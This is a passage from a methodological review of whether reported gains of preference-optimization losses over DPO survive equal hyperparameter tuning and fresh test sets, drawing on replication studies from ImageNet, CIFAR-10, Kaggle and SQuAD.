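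*The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) finds similar errors in psychology and machine learning. Psychologists may unintentionally steer their analyses toward statistical significance, and machine learning researchers may unintentionally steer theirs toward beating the best published score. Researchers in both fields sometimes decide how to prepare data or measure success after seeing the results. Machine learning papers also often omit the number of models trained and which attempts failed.

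Rerunning the same code on the same prompts checks the calculation but repeats every choice behind it. Hullman and colleagues argue that this makes benchmark claims hard to refute. A paper shows that a method reached a certain score on one dataset, and no new data can contradict that. Readers take the score as evidence about the method in general, but authors rarely describe the source of the test items well enough for anyone to draw another sample. A psychologist who repeats an experiment normally recruits new participants, which tests the general claim more directly.

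Exact reruns are not always possible either. Ayyagari planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older version as judge, but the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study. A paper that relies on a commercial judge could become impossible to reproduce for the same reason, even if its authors release everything they control.

Hullman and colleagues think machine learning may be easier to reform because its researchers often respond to an exposed weakness with a technical fix. New data can also be easier to collect, and for fields where this is true, Gelman and Loken recommend following an exploratory study with a replication whose analysis is fixed in advance. They cite a team of psychologists who found a strong link between political attitudes and perception, then repeated the experiment before publishing. The new sample gave the team a 99% chance of detecting an effect of the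 original size, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.59). A preference optimization team could run the same kind of check on several hundred new prompts, keeping the model, judge, instructions and scoring rule from its first evaluation.

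## Whether published gains survive equal tuning

Repeating an evaluation on new prompts would not reveal that a team had tuned its own method more than the baseline. Suppose the team tries dozens of settings for a new loss but trains DPO only once, with the settings from a published recipe. The new model may then beat the DPO model on any set of prompts because of the extra tuning, and it would be a mistake to credit the loss.

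Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) write in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* that researchers commonly run a grid search for a new method and compare its best result with a baseline at fixed default settings. Mahadik and colleagues found that DPO's performance depends strongly on its hyperparameters, so the resulting bias can be large.

Some authors tune their baselines. Meng and colleagues did so for SimPO, and *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists a search range for each objective. Others give every method the same settings. In one controlled test, Yuan and colleagues trained both DPO and their own method with $\beta = 0.01$ and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, taken from an existing DPO recipe. This isolates the effect of changing the loss at one setting, but that setting was chosen for DPO, and another might suit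 the new method better. Equal tuning requires a separate search for each method, with the same budget and the same rule for selecting the final settings.

Unequal tuning would also explain why some variants do worse in later papers by other groups than in the papers that introduced them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that its method beat all baselines by about 6 points on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B, and that two earlier variants, CPO and KTO, did not beat DPO.

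### Peak performance and typical performance

Ahrabian and colleagues compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, their own version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by response length. They trained Phi-3 Medium on preference pairs about safety and helpfulness, then used a reward model to score its responses to prompts from another dataset with similar aims. They tried five values of $\beta$ for DPO, six for LN-DPO and 24 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO, each with several learning rates and lengths of training. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU-hours.

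At their best settings, DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO performed similarly. The best DPO model outscored the SFT model on 60.7% of prompts, compared with about 62.0% for LN-DPO and about 63.7% for SimPO. In a direct comparison, SimPO beat DPO on 51.1% of prompts and lost on 47.5%, and its responses were 23% shorter.

The methods differed more at ordinary settings. When the team compared each method's 75th-percentile configuration, which did better than three quarters of those tried, DPO's share of wins against SimPO fell to 44.3%. A user who can try only a few configurations would therefore probably do better with SimPO, even though a long search would bring the two methods close together.

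SimPO's small lead at the peak is weak evidence, because SimPO had nearly five times as many method-specific settings as DPO and so more chances to benefit from luck. The team also chose its SFT checkpoint by test-set score. The 75th-percentile comparison largely avoids the bias from unequal numbers of settings, because a percentile does not rise with the number of runs as a maximum does. But it depends on which settings the researchers include. Lower values of $\beta$ worked better for DPO, and many DPO runs barely improved on the SFT model. Leaving out the two highest $\beta$ values, 0.3 and 0.5, would probably have made DPO look more robust.

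### Eight losses with a search for each

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with eight losses, using the same SFT data, preference pairs and training code throughout. They planned to try at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each loss. Their experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

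The team first had to alter two of the methods. ORPO and ASFT normally combine supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with preference training and lack DPO's $\beta$ parameter, so they gave both methods a separate SFT stage and a $\beta$. In a preliminary test on the 8B model, the separate SFT stage raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Much of ORPO's apparent weakness therefore came from the training procedure around its loss. Tuning the new $\beta$ added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT in the main set-up.

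The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates with standard errors of about 0.8 points, and the 95% intervals on Arena-Hard extend 1.5 to 2 points each way. The number of configurations is the number of $\beta$ values times the number of learning rates.

| Loss | Type | Configurations | AlpacaEval 2, best | AlpacaEval 2, mean of top three | Arena-Hard |
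|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 18 | 26.8% | 26.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 18 | 28.2% | 27.1% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 27.7% | 27.0% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 24 | 28.3% | 25.7% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28 | 23.2% | 22.5% | 17.3% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 36 | 23.2% | 22.5% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 24 | 23.2% | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 24 | 20.8% | 20.3% | 13.5% |

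No loss clearly beats DPO on AlpacaEval 2. ORPO leads DPO by 1.4 points, only about 1.2 times the standard error of the difference if the errors in the two scores are independent.

The Arena-Hard results can be roughly compared with those of the original SimPO experiments, which used the same training datasets and the earlier Llama-3-8B. SimPO's lead over DPO was 7.5 points in those experiments (23.4% to 15.9%) and is 2.5 points here, mostly because DPO does better. The original grids included four times as many configurations for SimPO as for DPO, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues tried more for DPO than for SimPO. Their best DPO model used $\beta = 0.003$ and a learning rate of $1\times10^{-6}$, less than a third of the $\beta$ and twice the learning rate in the recipe that Yuan and colleagues followed. Better tuning of DPO probably explains part of the change, but the newer base model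 and differences in evaluation may also have contributed.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

One difference did survive the search. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the preferred response's score $r_w$ and the rejected response's score $r_l$, while a pointwise loss treats each score separately:

$$
\ell_{\text{pair}} = \phi(r_w - r_l), \qquad \ell_{\text{point}} = \psi_+(r_w) + \psi_-(r_l)
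$$

Adding the same amount to both responses' scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged but usually changes a pointwise one. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise training therefore uses some of the model's capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt up or down, which doesn't help rank the responses. They tested this by training very small networks on artificial data. When the data gave some prompts higher scores than others, pairwise losses had a clear advantage in medium-sized networks, but it disappeared in the largest ones.

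On Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise losses scored an average of 5.1 points higher than the pointwise ones on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 points higher on Arena-Hard. Eight methods can form two groups of four in 70 ways, and the pairwise–pointwise split gave the largest difference, so the p-value is $1/70$, or 0.014, the lowest the test allows. This p-value is valid only if the researchers chose the grouping before they saw the scores, because separating the top four methods from the bottom four afterwards would always give 0.014.

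Replications provide better evidence. With Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss also beat every pointwise loss on both benchmarks. The same was true with Qwen 2.5 14B on mathematics problems, where no LLM judge was involved. But with Llama 3.2 3B, all eight losses had best length-controlled win rates between 10.3% and 11.4%, and the pairwise advantage was only 0.5 points (p = 0.057).

At 8B, the pointwise losses had at least as many configurations as any pairwise one, so unequal search does not explain the difference. The range of learning rates might explain some of it. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest rate the team tried, so lower rates might have improved them. DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate, so they might also have improved with higher ones.

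### Test-tuning in a controlled comparison

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned their settings on AlpacaEval 2, the same benchmark they report results on. According to their appendix, for each $\beta$ they chose the learning rate with the highest length-controlled win rate, and their main results table gives the highest win rate found for each loss. They had 2,000 held-out preference pairs but used them to measure divergence from the reference model, not to choose settings.

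To check that no result depended on a single lucky configuration, the team averaged the top three configurations for each loss. At 8B, the lowest pairwise average, 25.7%, was still well above the highest pointwise average, 22.8%. But the order within the pairwise group changed. ORPO had the best single configuration but the lowest top-three average, because its next two configurations averaged 24.4%.

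This check helps guard against lucky results in individual runs, but less against luck in the prompts, which all three configurations share. Arena-Hard is a stronger check because it has different prompts and the selection appears to have relied on AlpacaEval 2. The pairwise advantage is about as large on Arena-Hard, so adaptive overfitting to AlpacaEval 2 is unlikely to be its main cause.

### Twenty variants at shared settings

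Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared more losses but tuned none of them, so no variant could gain an advantage from a longer search for good settings. Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct with DPO and 19 variants, five times each with different seeds, on pairs of the model's own answers to school mathematics problems. Li then tested the trained models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 such problems with fixed answers.

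DPO averaged 49.8% accuracy. Eleven variants averaged higher, led by ORPO at 53.9%, but none passed Li's test for statistical significance. With 19 comparisons, chance alone will often produce a p-value below 0.05, so Li used the Bonferroni correction, dividing that threshold by 19 to get about 0.0026. ORPO's 4.1-point lead had a p-value of 0.013. The only significant difference was for SimPO, which scored 11.5 points below DPO.

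Li concludes that changing the loss function makes little difference and that practitioners can use ordinary DPO. The experiment is too small to support that conclusion so strongly. Li writes that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations (1 point). With the corrected threshold, that chance is only about 2%. If two methods both varied as much as DPO did, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, they would have to differ by nearly 8 points for an 80% chance of detection. Without the correction, the 95% interval for ORPO's lead runs from about 1 to 7 points, so a useful improvement remains quite possible.

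A software default also kept the training data in the same order for every seed, and 12 of the 20 variants finished all five runs with identical losses. Those identical losses are hard to reconcile with the accuracy differences Li reports between runs of every variant. Li fixed the bug and retrained SFT and four preference methods with three seeds each. The ranking of the five methods did not change, but IPO now beat DPO on every seed, by an average of 3.2 points, which is more than the roughly 1 point Li attributes to the choice of loss.

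Shared settings probably hurt SimPO. Li describes the settings as each method's published defaults, but the listed values for SimPO are $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. A preferred response meets SimPO's margin when its average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected response's by more than $\gamma/\beta$. That ratio is 5 in Li's experiment, so the preferred response's tokens must be about 150 times as probable as the rejected response's, in geometric average. Gorbatovski and colleagues followed a recommendation from the SimPO paper and kept the ratio at 0.5, so the tokens need to be only about 1.6 times as probable. The best $\beta$ in their main experiments was 1 or 2. Fan and colleagues argue that SimPO's two settings are hard to choose.

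Even with these settings, SimPO scored highest when Li used a 7B model, solving 85.8% of GSM8K problems, compared with 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for the SFT model. Li trained these models with LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. A separate comparison at 3B showed little difference between LoRA and full training, so Li attributes the reversal to model size.

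The reversal also depends on the scoring rule. The 85.8% counts only answers in the required format. Under a more flexible rule for finding the final number, DPO scored 85.0% and SimPO 81.0%, which put SimPO fourth of the five methods. SimPO's success at 7B may therefore have more to do with formatting than with mathematical ability.

The results may not apply to general chat either. At 1.5B parameters, five of the methods differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K, but by only 0.5 points on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Li did not test open-ended requests or use an LLM judge, so the study provides little direct evidence about gains on AlpacaEval 2.

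### An equal grid for seventeen algorithms

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, came closer to equal tuning. They compared 17 algorithms, including reinforcement learning methods as well as DPO and its relatives, in more than 3,500 training runs. After consulting the original authors, they chose three hyperparameters for each algorithm and tried three values of each, giving 27 combinations per task. They trained models with 2 billion parameters on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful and harmless replies.

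DPO was among the best methods. With a 7B model as the judge, DPO beat the SFT model on 69% of prompts in both tasks. IPO matched it on summaries but won only 51% on the other task, and KTO won 57% and 59%. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, did better than DPO on summaries, at 75%, and about the same on the other task, at 68%.

Each win rate comes from only 200 prompts, so its standard error is about 3.3 points, and the team estimated that the judge was right 70% of the time. GRPO's 6-point lead on summaries could easily be chance, but DPO's 18-point lead over IPO on the other task is too large for sampling error to explain. Equal budgets removed most of the evidence that newer preference losses improve on DPO, though some differences between methods remained. This study's version of DPO collects new preferences during training, so the result may not apply to the usual version, which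 uses a fixed dataset.

Spangher and colleagues narrowed down the candidates using automatic summary scores and rewards before they measured win rates. Because they did not select directly on win rates, their win rates should have a smaller adaptivity gap than the AlpacaEval 2 results of Gorbatovski and colleagues.

### The precedent from image generation

Something similar happened in research on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train one network to generate images and another to distinguish them from real ones. Researchers had proposed many new GAN losses, each with reported gains. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) tested seven of them with the same architecture on four datasets, using a random hyperparameter search for each loss on each dataset.

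Most of the losses reached similar scores when the search was long enough, and none consistently beat the "non-saturating" loss from the original GAN paper. Lucic and colleagues concluded that reported improvements could come from more computation and tuning. They recommended reporting the distribution of results instead of the best result, since the ranking can depend on how many settings a researcher tries.

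Li presents the DPO result as a parallel to this finding, but Li compared methods at shared settings, while Lucic and colleagues compared them after tuning. Lucic and colleagues had considered using the settings that each method's authors suggested, but found that they needed to tune every model themselves. Gorbatovski and colleagues provide the closer parallel because they also compared methods after tuning, and they found that one type of loss remained better.

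The main score in the GAN study cannot detect overfitting. It compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, so a model that stored the training images would get a perfect score. Lucic and colleagues therefore proposed additional tests, based on approximate precision and recall, that can measure how much a model overfits.

### Three explanations for a vanished gain

When a published gain disappears under equal tuning, the original study may have under-tuned the baseline, benefited from a lucky training run, or overfitted adaptively to the benchmark's prompts. The table shows how each cause, acting alone, would change the original lead on average in three follow-up experiments. The last experiment scores every model on the original prompts.

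| Cause of the original lead | Same models, new prompts | Same settings, new seeds | Baseline tuned as heavily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-tuned baseline | Stays | Stays | Shrinks |
| Lucky training run | Stays | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Adaptive overfitting | Shrinks | May shrink partly | Shrinks |

The comparisons by Gorbatovski, Spangher and their colleagues are mainly of the last kind, in which all three causes would produce the same result. The fall in SimPO's Arena-Hard lead from 7.5 points to 2.5 therefore doesn't measure the adaptivity gap. Better settings for DPO and other changes in the experiment could explain all 5 points, without any overfitting to the prompts.

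A gain can survive equal tuning and still be partly due to adaptive overfitting. If earlier researchers developed a loss by keeping the changes that raised its AlpacaEval 2 score, some of its advantage may be luck with those prompts. Tuning the loss and DPO equally on the same prompts would not remove that part of the advantage.

To separate the causes, researchers would need to run all three experiments: score the released models on new prompts, retrain them with new seeds, and tune the baseline on a separate validation set. An early study of text generation, *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018), included the retraining step. It tried 100 random configurations and then trained the best one seven more times. It found that the best result in a search was usually partly due to a lucky seed, so it reported the mean and spread of the seven new runs.

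## What newly collected test sets show

A direct way to measure overfitting to a test set is to collect new items, score existing models on them and compare the results with the published scores. Data held back from the original collection would be ideal, but few benchmark creators kept any, so most studies repeat the collection procedure as closely as they can. The best-known examples come from image classification, where researchers had reused the same test sets for about a decade.

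### Reading a drop in scores

A lower score on new items doesn't prove overfitting, because the items may be harder. Recht and colleagues rescored many models from different years to distinguish between these explanations.

A scatter plot can show each model as a point, with its old score on the horizontal axis and its new score on the vertical axis. If the new items match the old ones and nobody has overfitted, the points lie along the diagonal. If the new items are harder, all the points fall below the diagonal, but better models still score higher. With adaptive overfitting, the points form a curve that flattens, because later models come from more rounds of tuning on the old items, so their old scores keep rising while their new scores level off. The table gives invented scores for both cases.

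| Model | Old score | New score if the items are harder | New score if later models overfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 70% | 60% | 69% |
| Second | 75% | 66% | 73% |
| Third | 80% | 72% | 75% |
| Latest | 85% | 78% | 76% |

As Recht and colleagues point out, this test cannot detect overfitting if reuse of the test set inflated every model's score by the same amount, because the points would still form a straight line. Ruling out such overfitting would require new items drawn from exactly the same source as the old ones.

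### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The photographs in CIFAR-10 come from a much larger collection called Tiny Images. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues drew about 2,000 new images from that collection. They matched the mix of search keywords behind the original images, such as "stealth bomber" within the airplane class. One researcher selected candidates under the original labeling instructions, another reviewed them, and the team removed near-duplicates of existing images. Nobody ran a classifier on the new images until the set was complete.

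All 30 models scored lower on the new set. The accuracy of widely used networks fell from about 93% to 85%, while the best model fell only from 97% to 93% and stayed in first place. Retuning the hyperparameters recovered only about 0.6 points. Some small gains on the old set were larger on the new one. For example, adding a training technique called Cutout to one network raised its accuracy by 0.12 points on the old images and about 1.5 points on the new ones.

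The 2019 study added newer CIFAR-10 models and a new test set of 10,000 images for ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. On average, each extra point of accuracy on the original test set came with 1.69 extra points on the new test set for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. If overfitting had worsened over time, these gains would have been below 1 point.

A slope above 1 can arise simply because the new images are harder. A model that already gets 98% right has few images left to lose, so extra difficulty costs it fewer points than a weaker model. Recht and colleagues found that a probit scale, which converts each accuracy into a position on the normal curve, fits the results better than raw percentages. In their illustrative model, a uniform increase in difficulty lowers every score by the same amount on this scale. Converting some of their published CIFAR-10 accuracies gives:

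| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop on probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 0.45 |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |

The drop is nearly the same for the weakest and strongest models, as expected if the new images are just harder. However, the new accuracies have 95% intervals of about a point or more each way, so the best model could have an adaptivity gap of about 1 point. On ImageNet, the probit drop grows slightly, from 0.31 for AlexNet, an early neural network, to 0.36 for the best model. That increase equals about 1.5 points of accuracy for the best model and could come from overfitting or from a wider spread of difficulty among the new images.

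### A bias in the replication itself

The 11-to-14-point drop on ImageNet was surprisingly large for a set built to match the original. The procedure relied on crowd workers, who saw a grid of images and selected those that showed a given object. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who chose it. Recht and colleagues used this measure to build three versions of the new test set:

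| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images' frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Require a frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the most often selected images | 93% | +2.1 points |

Changing this one rule moved accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the least and most accurate neural networks newer than AlexNet. The matched version was meant to be the fair comparison, but *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that it was harder than intended.

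The cause is similar to the winner's curse. Only about ten workers rated each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. ImageNet's creators had already filtered its images, so the pool of new candidates was generally poorer. If eight of ten workers select an image from the poorer pool, its true frequency is probably below 80%, because many mediocre images in that pool get high ratings by chance. An ImageNet image with the same rating is more likely to have a true frequency that high.

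In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, if a new set is matched using $n$ workers per image, a share $n/(n+\alpha+\beta)$ of it follows the intended distribution and the rest follows the unfiltered pool. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the pool's spread of frequencies. With ten workers and $\alpha=\beta=2$, 29% of the new set would follow the unfiltered pool.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* reports new ratings of ImageNet and ImageNet-v2 images, with 40 workers per image judging whether it matched its label. On average, 85.2% of workers said yes for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the earlier ratings had put the new images slightly ahead. Correcting for the remaining noise in the ratings reduced the models' average accuracy drop on the new test set from 11.7 points to 3.6 (± 1.5). The slope of new accuracy against original accuracy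 across models fell from 1.13 to 1.01 (± 0.09).

This correction weakens the claim that later ImageNet models gained more on new images than on old ones. It is not evidence of diminishing returns either, since the points still form a line with a slope near 1. Engstrom and colleagues could not determine how much of the remaining 3.6 points came from adaptive overfitting and how much from other differences between the sets. If the corrected set is no easier than the original, overfitting accounts for at most about 3.6 points on average.

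### Kaggle and SQuAD

Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of matching old and new data. Kaggle normally splits each test set at random into a public part, used for the scores entrants see during the contest, and a private part, used for the final ranking. The difference between a model's public and private scores is therefore a fairly clean estimate of its adaptivity gap. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

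In almost all of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores agreed closely. One speech-recognition contest drew 24,263 submissions with only 3,171 public examples, but its best entries scored slightly higher on the private examples than on the public ones. In another large contest, the top tenth of submissions scored about 1 point higher on the public examples than on the private ones. Overfitting probably did occur, since in the largest contests a model that assumes no overfitting fitted teams' first submissions better than the highest-scoring ones. The effect was usually below 1 point.

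Five competitions had larger gaps. One did not have a properly random split. The other four had very little data: a public set of 90 examples, private sets of 100 and 209, and a dataset of brain recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues reasonably did not count these as examples of adaptive overfitting, because small tests also produce large gaps by chance. They suggest using at least 10,000 test examples.

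*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) extended the evidence to language. In the SQuAD benchmark, a model reads a Wikipedia passage and marks the words that answer a question. Its F1 score measures how much the marked words overlap with a human answer. To build a new test set, the team drew 48 unused articles from SQuAD's original list, took their text from around the date of SQuAD's release, and paid crowd workers to write questions under nearly the same instructions. They also built three test sets from other kinds of text and ran more than 100 submitted models on all four new sets.

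| Source of new passages | Average drop in F1 | Slope | Drop for human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 (average difference) | 0.92 | Little change |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 1.02 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 1.19 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 1.36 | 3.0 |

Changing the source of the text affected scores far more than collecting new questions from the same source. Miller and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of adaptive overfitting, because the Wikipedia scores follow a straight line instead of leveling off. But the line's slope is 0.92, so about 3 points of a 40-point improvement did not carry over, which could be due to mild overfitting or a small difference in the questions.

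Scores on the original SQuAD data also suggest little adaptive overfitting. Developers use the public development set heavily to choose models, but all except three models scored about the same on it as on the hidden test set.

### Why the damage was mild

The Ladder argument, that researchers respond mainly to clear improvements, is one possible explanation. Another is that competing models make many of the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed on only 62%. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%, so those images can't help anyone choose between the models.

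For two models with the same accuracy $p$ that agree in this sense on a share $\eta$ of items, the correlation between their errors is

$$
\rho = 1 - \frac{1-\eta}{2p(1-p)}
$$

The ImageNet figures, with an average accuracy of 75.6%, give a correlation of about 0.6 between models. The same study also ran an automated search over network designs for CIFAR-10, and the correlation among 20 randomly chosen models from that search was also about 0.6. These models agreed on 97.5% of images, but at 96.8% accuracy they would have agreed on about 94% by chance.

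By the best-of-$K$ formula, a correlation of 0.6 reduces the winner's expected excess by a little over a third, but test size matters more. A standard calculation in the same study shows that ImageNet's 50,000 images are enough to score 257,397 models, all fixed in advance, to within 1 point with 95% confidence. Accounting for the models' similarity raises that number about fourfold. With 805 prompts, the measured win rate of a single model whose true rate is 30% would be off by more than a point over half the time.

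Having more possible answers per question also helps protect a test set from overfitting. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt proved that in the worst case, the number of queries needed to reach a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. They also attacked ImageNet using the predictions of an existing model. Their most effective strategy chose between that model's two most likely classes, which largely removed the protection of having 1,000 classes, but 5,000 queries still raised the score by only about 3 points. For random guessing, the majority-vote formula gives a gain of about 7 points on a two-answer test of the same size and 42 points on one with 805 questions.

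### Language models and contamination

Replications are harder to interpret for large language models because the models may have been trained on the old test items. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem using GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new human-written problems that match the GSM8K mathematics benchmark in features such as the number of steps and how often people solve them.

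Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while many of the strongest models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that partial memorization caused some of the difference. The drops therefore combine the effects of contamination and any adaptive overfitting.

More recent work has focused on generating new tests automatically. Liang and colleagues build private tests from new scientific papers and plan a new edition every six months. When they regenerated one edition 32 times from the same papers, a Llama 3 model's scores had a standard deviation below 1 point. Rank correlations with Chatbot Arena were only 0.61 to 0.76, partly because the tests involve ordering sentences and filling gaps, which are different skills from answering a user.

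Public benchmarks mostly use other tasks, so a better comparison would use two editions of the private test. The team publishes each edition after use, so later developers can tune their models on it. Rescoring those models on the next edition would keep the task the same, although the papers' subjects might change.

### No close replication for alignment

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the best-known new version of an alignment benchmark, also changes too much at once to isolate the effect of adaptive overfitting. The original RewardBench tests whether reward models rank a good response above a bad one. *RewardBench 2* uses new human-written prompts, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on it on average.

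On most of the new test's questions, the reward model must pick the best of four responses instead of two, so random guessing gets 25% instead of 50%. A reward model that ranks any given pair correctly 90% of the time would pick the best of four only 73% of the time if its three comparisons with the bad responses were independent. That is a 17-point drop without any overfitting or harder prompts. In practice the comparisons share the good response, which would make the drop somewhat smaller. The 20-point difference therefore doesn't measure how far developers had overfitted to the first version.

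Nobody appears to have published a close replication of AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard v0.1, MT-Bench or a widely used safety benchmark. Arena-Hard v2.0 has new prompts, but its organizers also changed the usual judge and the baseline, so a model's scores on the two versions are not comparable.

### From image labels to preference judgments

Without such a replication, the case for trusting preference benchmarks depends partly on whether they resemble older benchmarks in several respects.

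| | Image benchmarks | Preference benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 10,000 to 50,000 | 80 to 805 |
| Scoring | Fixed labels | Verdicts that can change on a rerun |
| Possible answers or outcomes | 10 to 1,000 classes | Mainly win or loss |
| Measure of success | Mostly accuracy | Several benchmarks and criteria |
| Correlation between models' errors | About 0.6 | Unknown, probably higher |

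The clearest difference is test-set size. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 examples, while Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000, and MT-Bench has fewer questions than the smallest test set among their outliers. If two ImageNet models disagree on 15% of images, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.17 points. On AlpacaEval 2, the standard error is about 1.0 point for two models that each have a 30% win rate and whose per-example results have a correlation of 0.8. A 2.6-point lead, like SimPO's over DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would therefore be 15 standard errors on ImageNet but only about 2.5 on AlpacaEval 2.

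Preference-trained models may well resemble one another more than ImageNet models do, since many papers fine-tune the same base model on the same data. This is the strongest reason to expect mild overfitting in preference optimization. But the correlation between models would have to exceed 0.99 for similarity alone to reduce the standard error on 805 prompts to ImageNet's 0.17 points.

Judge noise makes such a high correlation implausible. When Yorke reran an unchanged judge on the same responses, 21.2% of outcomes changed. By comparison, two different ImageNet models disagree on only 15% of images. The comparison is rough because Yorke counted ties as a separate outcome and studied two closely matched models, but it shows how much randomness a judge can add.

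Win-or-loss scoring also lacks the protection that having many classes provides, although that protection matters mainly against deliberate attacks. Using several criteria is another difference, and Allouah and Duchi showed that it can weaken the Ladder's protection.

None of these differences proves that researchers have severely overfit to preference benchmarks. These benchmarks have been in use for less time than ImageNet had been, and in the controlled experiments of Fregonara and colleagues, tuning on much smaller test sets inflated scores by only 1 or 2 points. The older replications support the view that large gains usually survive on new data, but they provide much less support for gains of 1 to 3 points on a few hundred prompts.

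### A replication of Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard v0.1 would be a good benchmark to replicate because its prompts came from a much larger pool. Li and colleagues kept only two prompts from each of 250 topics, and topics in the full pool averaged about 50 prompts. If they still have the pool, they could use the original rule to draw eight more from each of those topics, for 2,000 new prompts. This would avoid the bias that Engstrom and colleagues found, which arose from matching two different pools on noisy ratings.

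The replication should include about 30 published methods, each with the DPO baseline from its own paper and the SFT model it was trained from. Developers did not choose the SFT models for their win rates after preference training, so a change in their scores would mainly reflect the difficulty of the new prompts. The team should also test whether the models have memorized prompts, since contamination would produce the same pattern as overfitting.

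The judge, its instructions and the benchmark's baseline responses should stay the same. If the original GPT-4 Turbo judge is no longer available, the team could score both sets of prompts with one substitute. That comparison would still reveal luck with the prompts, but it would miss some of the luck that came from the old judge's particular verdicts, because changing the judge would remove it from both sets of scores.

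The main result would be how much each method's lead over DPO shrinks on the new prompts. If both models have a true win rate near $p$, the standard error of that change is

$$
\sqrt{2p(1-p)(1-\rho)\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{old}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{new}}}\right)}
$$

With $p = 0.3$, $\rho = 0.8$, 500 old prompts and 2,000 new ones, the standard error is about 1.4 points for one method, which is too large for the study to detect a small effect. Averaging over 30 methods with independent errors reduces it to about 0.26 points, which would give the study an 80% chance of detecting an average shrinkage of about 0.7 points. For comparison, the best-of-$K$ formula predicts a false lead of 0.8 points on 500 prompts when a team tries 30 configurations of its own method and five of an equally good baseline.

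Judging the 60 trained models in both orders would take 240,000 judgments, plus those for the SFT models. Doubling the number of new prompts would reduce the standard error only slightly, to 0.25 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 old prompts. Adding more methods would help more if their errors are largely independent.

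## Automated searches for alignment methods

The mild overfitting seen on older benchmarks came mostly from human researchers, who need days or weeks to design and test each idea. AI agents can now propose, train and score more than a hundred methods in two days, and they can use every earlier score when proposing the next one. A test set therefore receives many more adaptive queries, which weakens the guarantees for reusing it.

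### Losses proposed by GPT-4

*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early automated search for new preference optimization losses. The team had GPT-4 write a loss function as code, used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with the same settings as for DPO, and scored the model on MT-Bench. The team then gave GPT-4 the score and had it propose another loss. After about 100 losses, the team chose seven strong ones to evaluate on other tasks.

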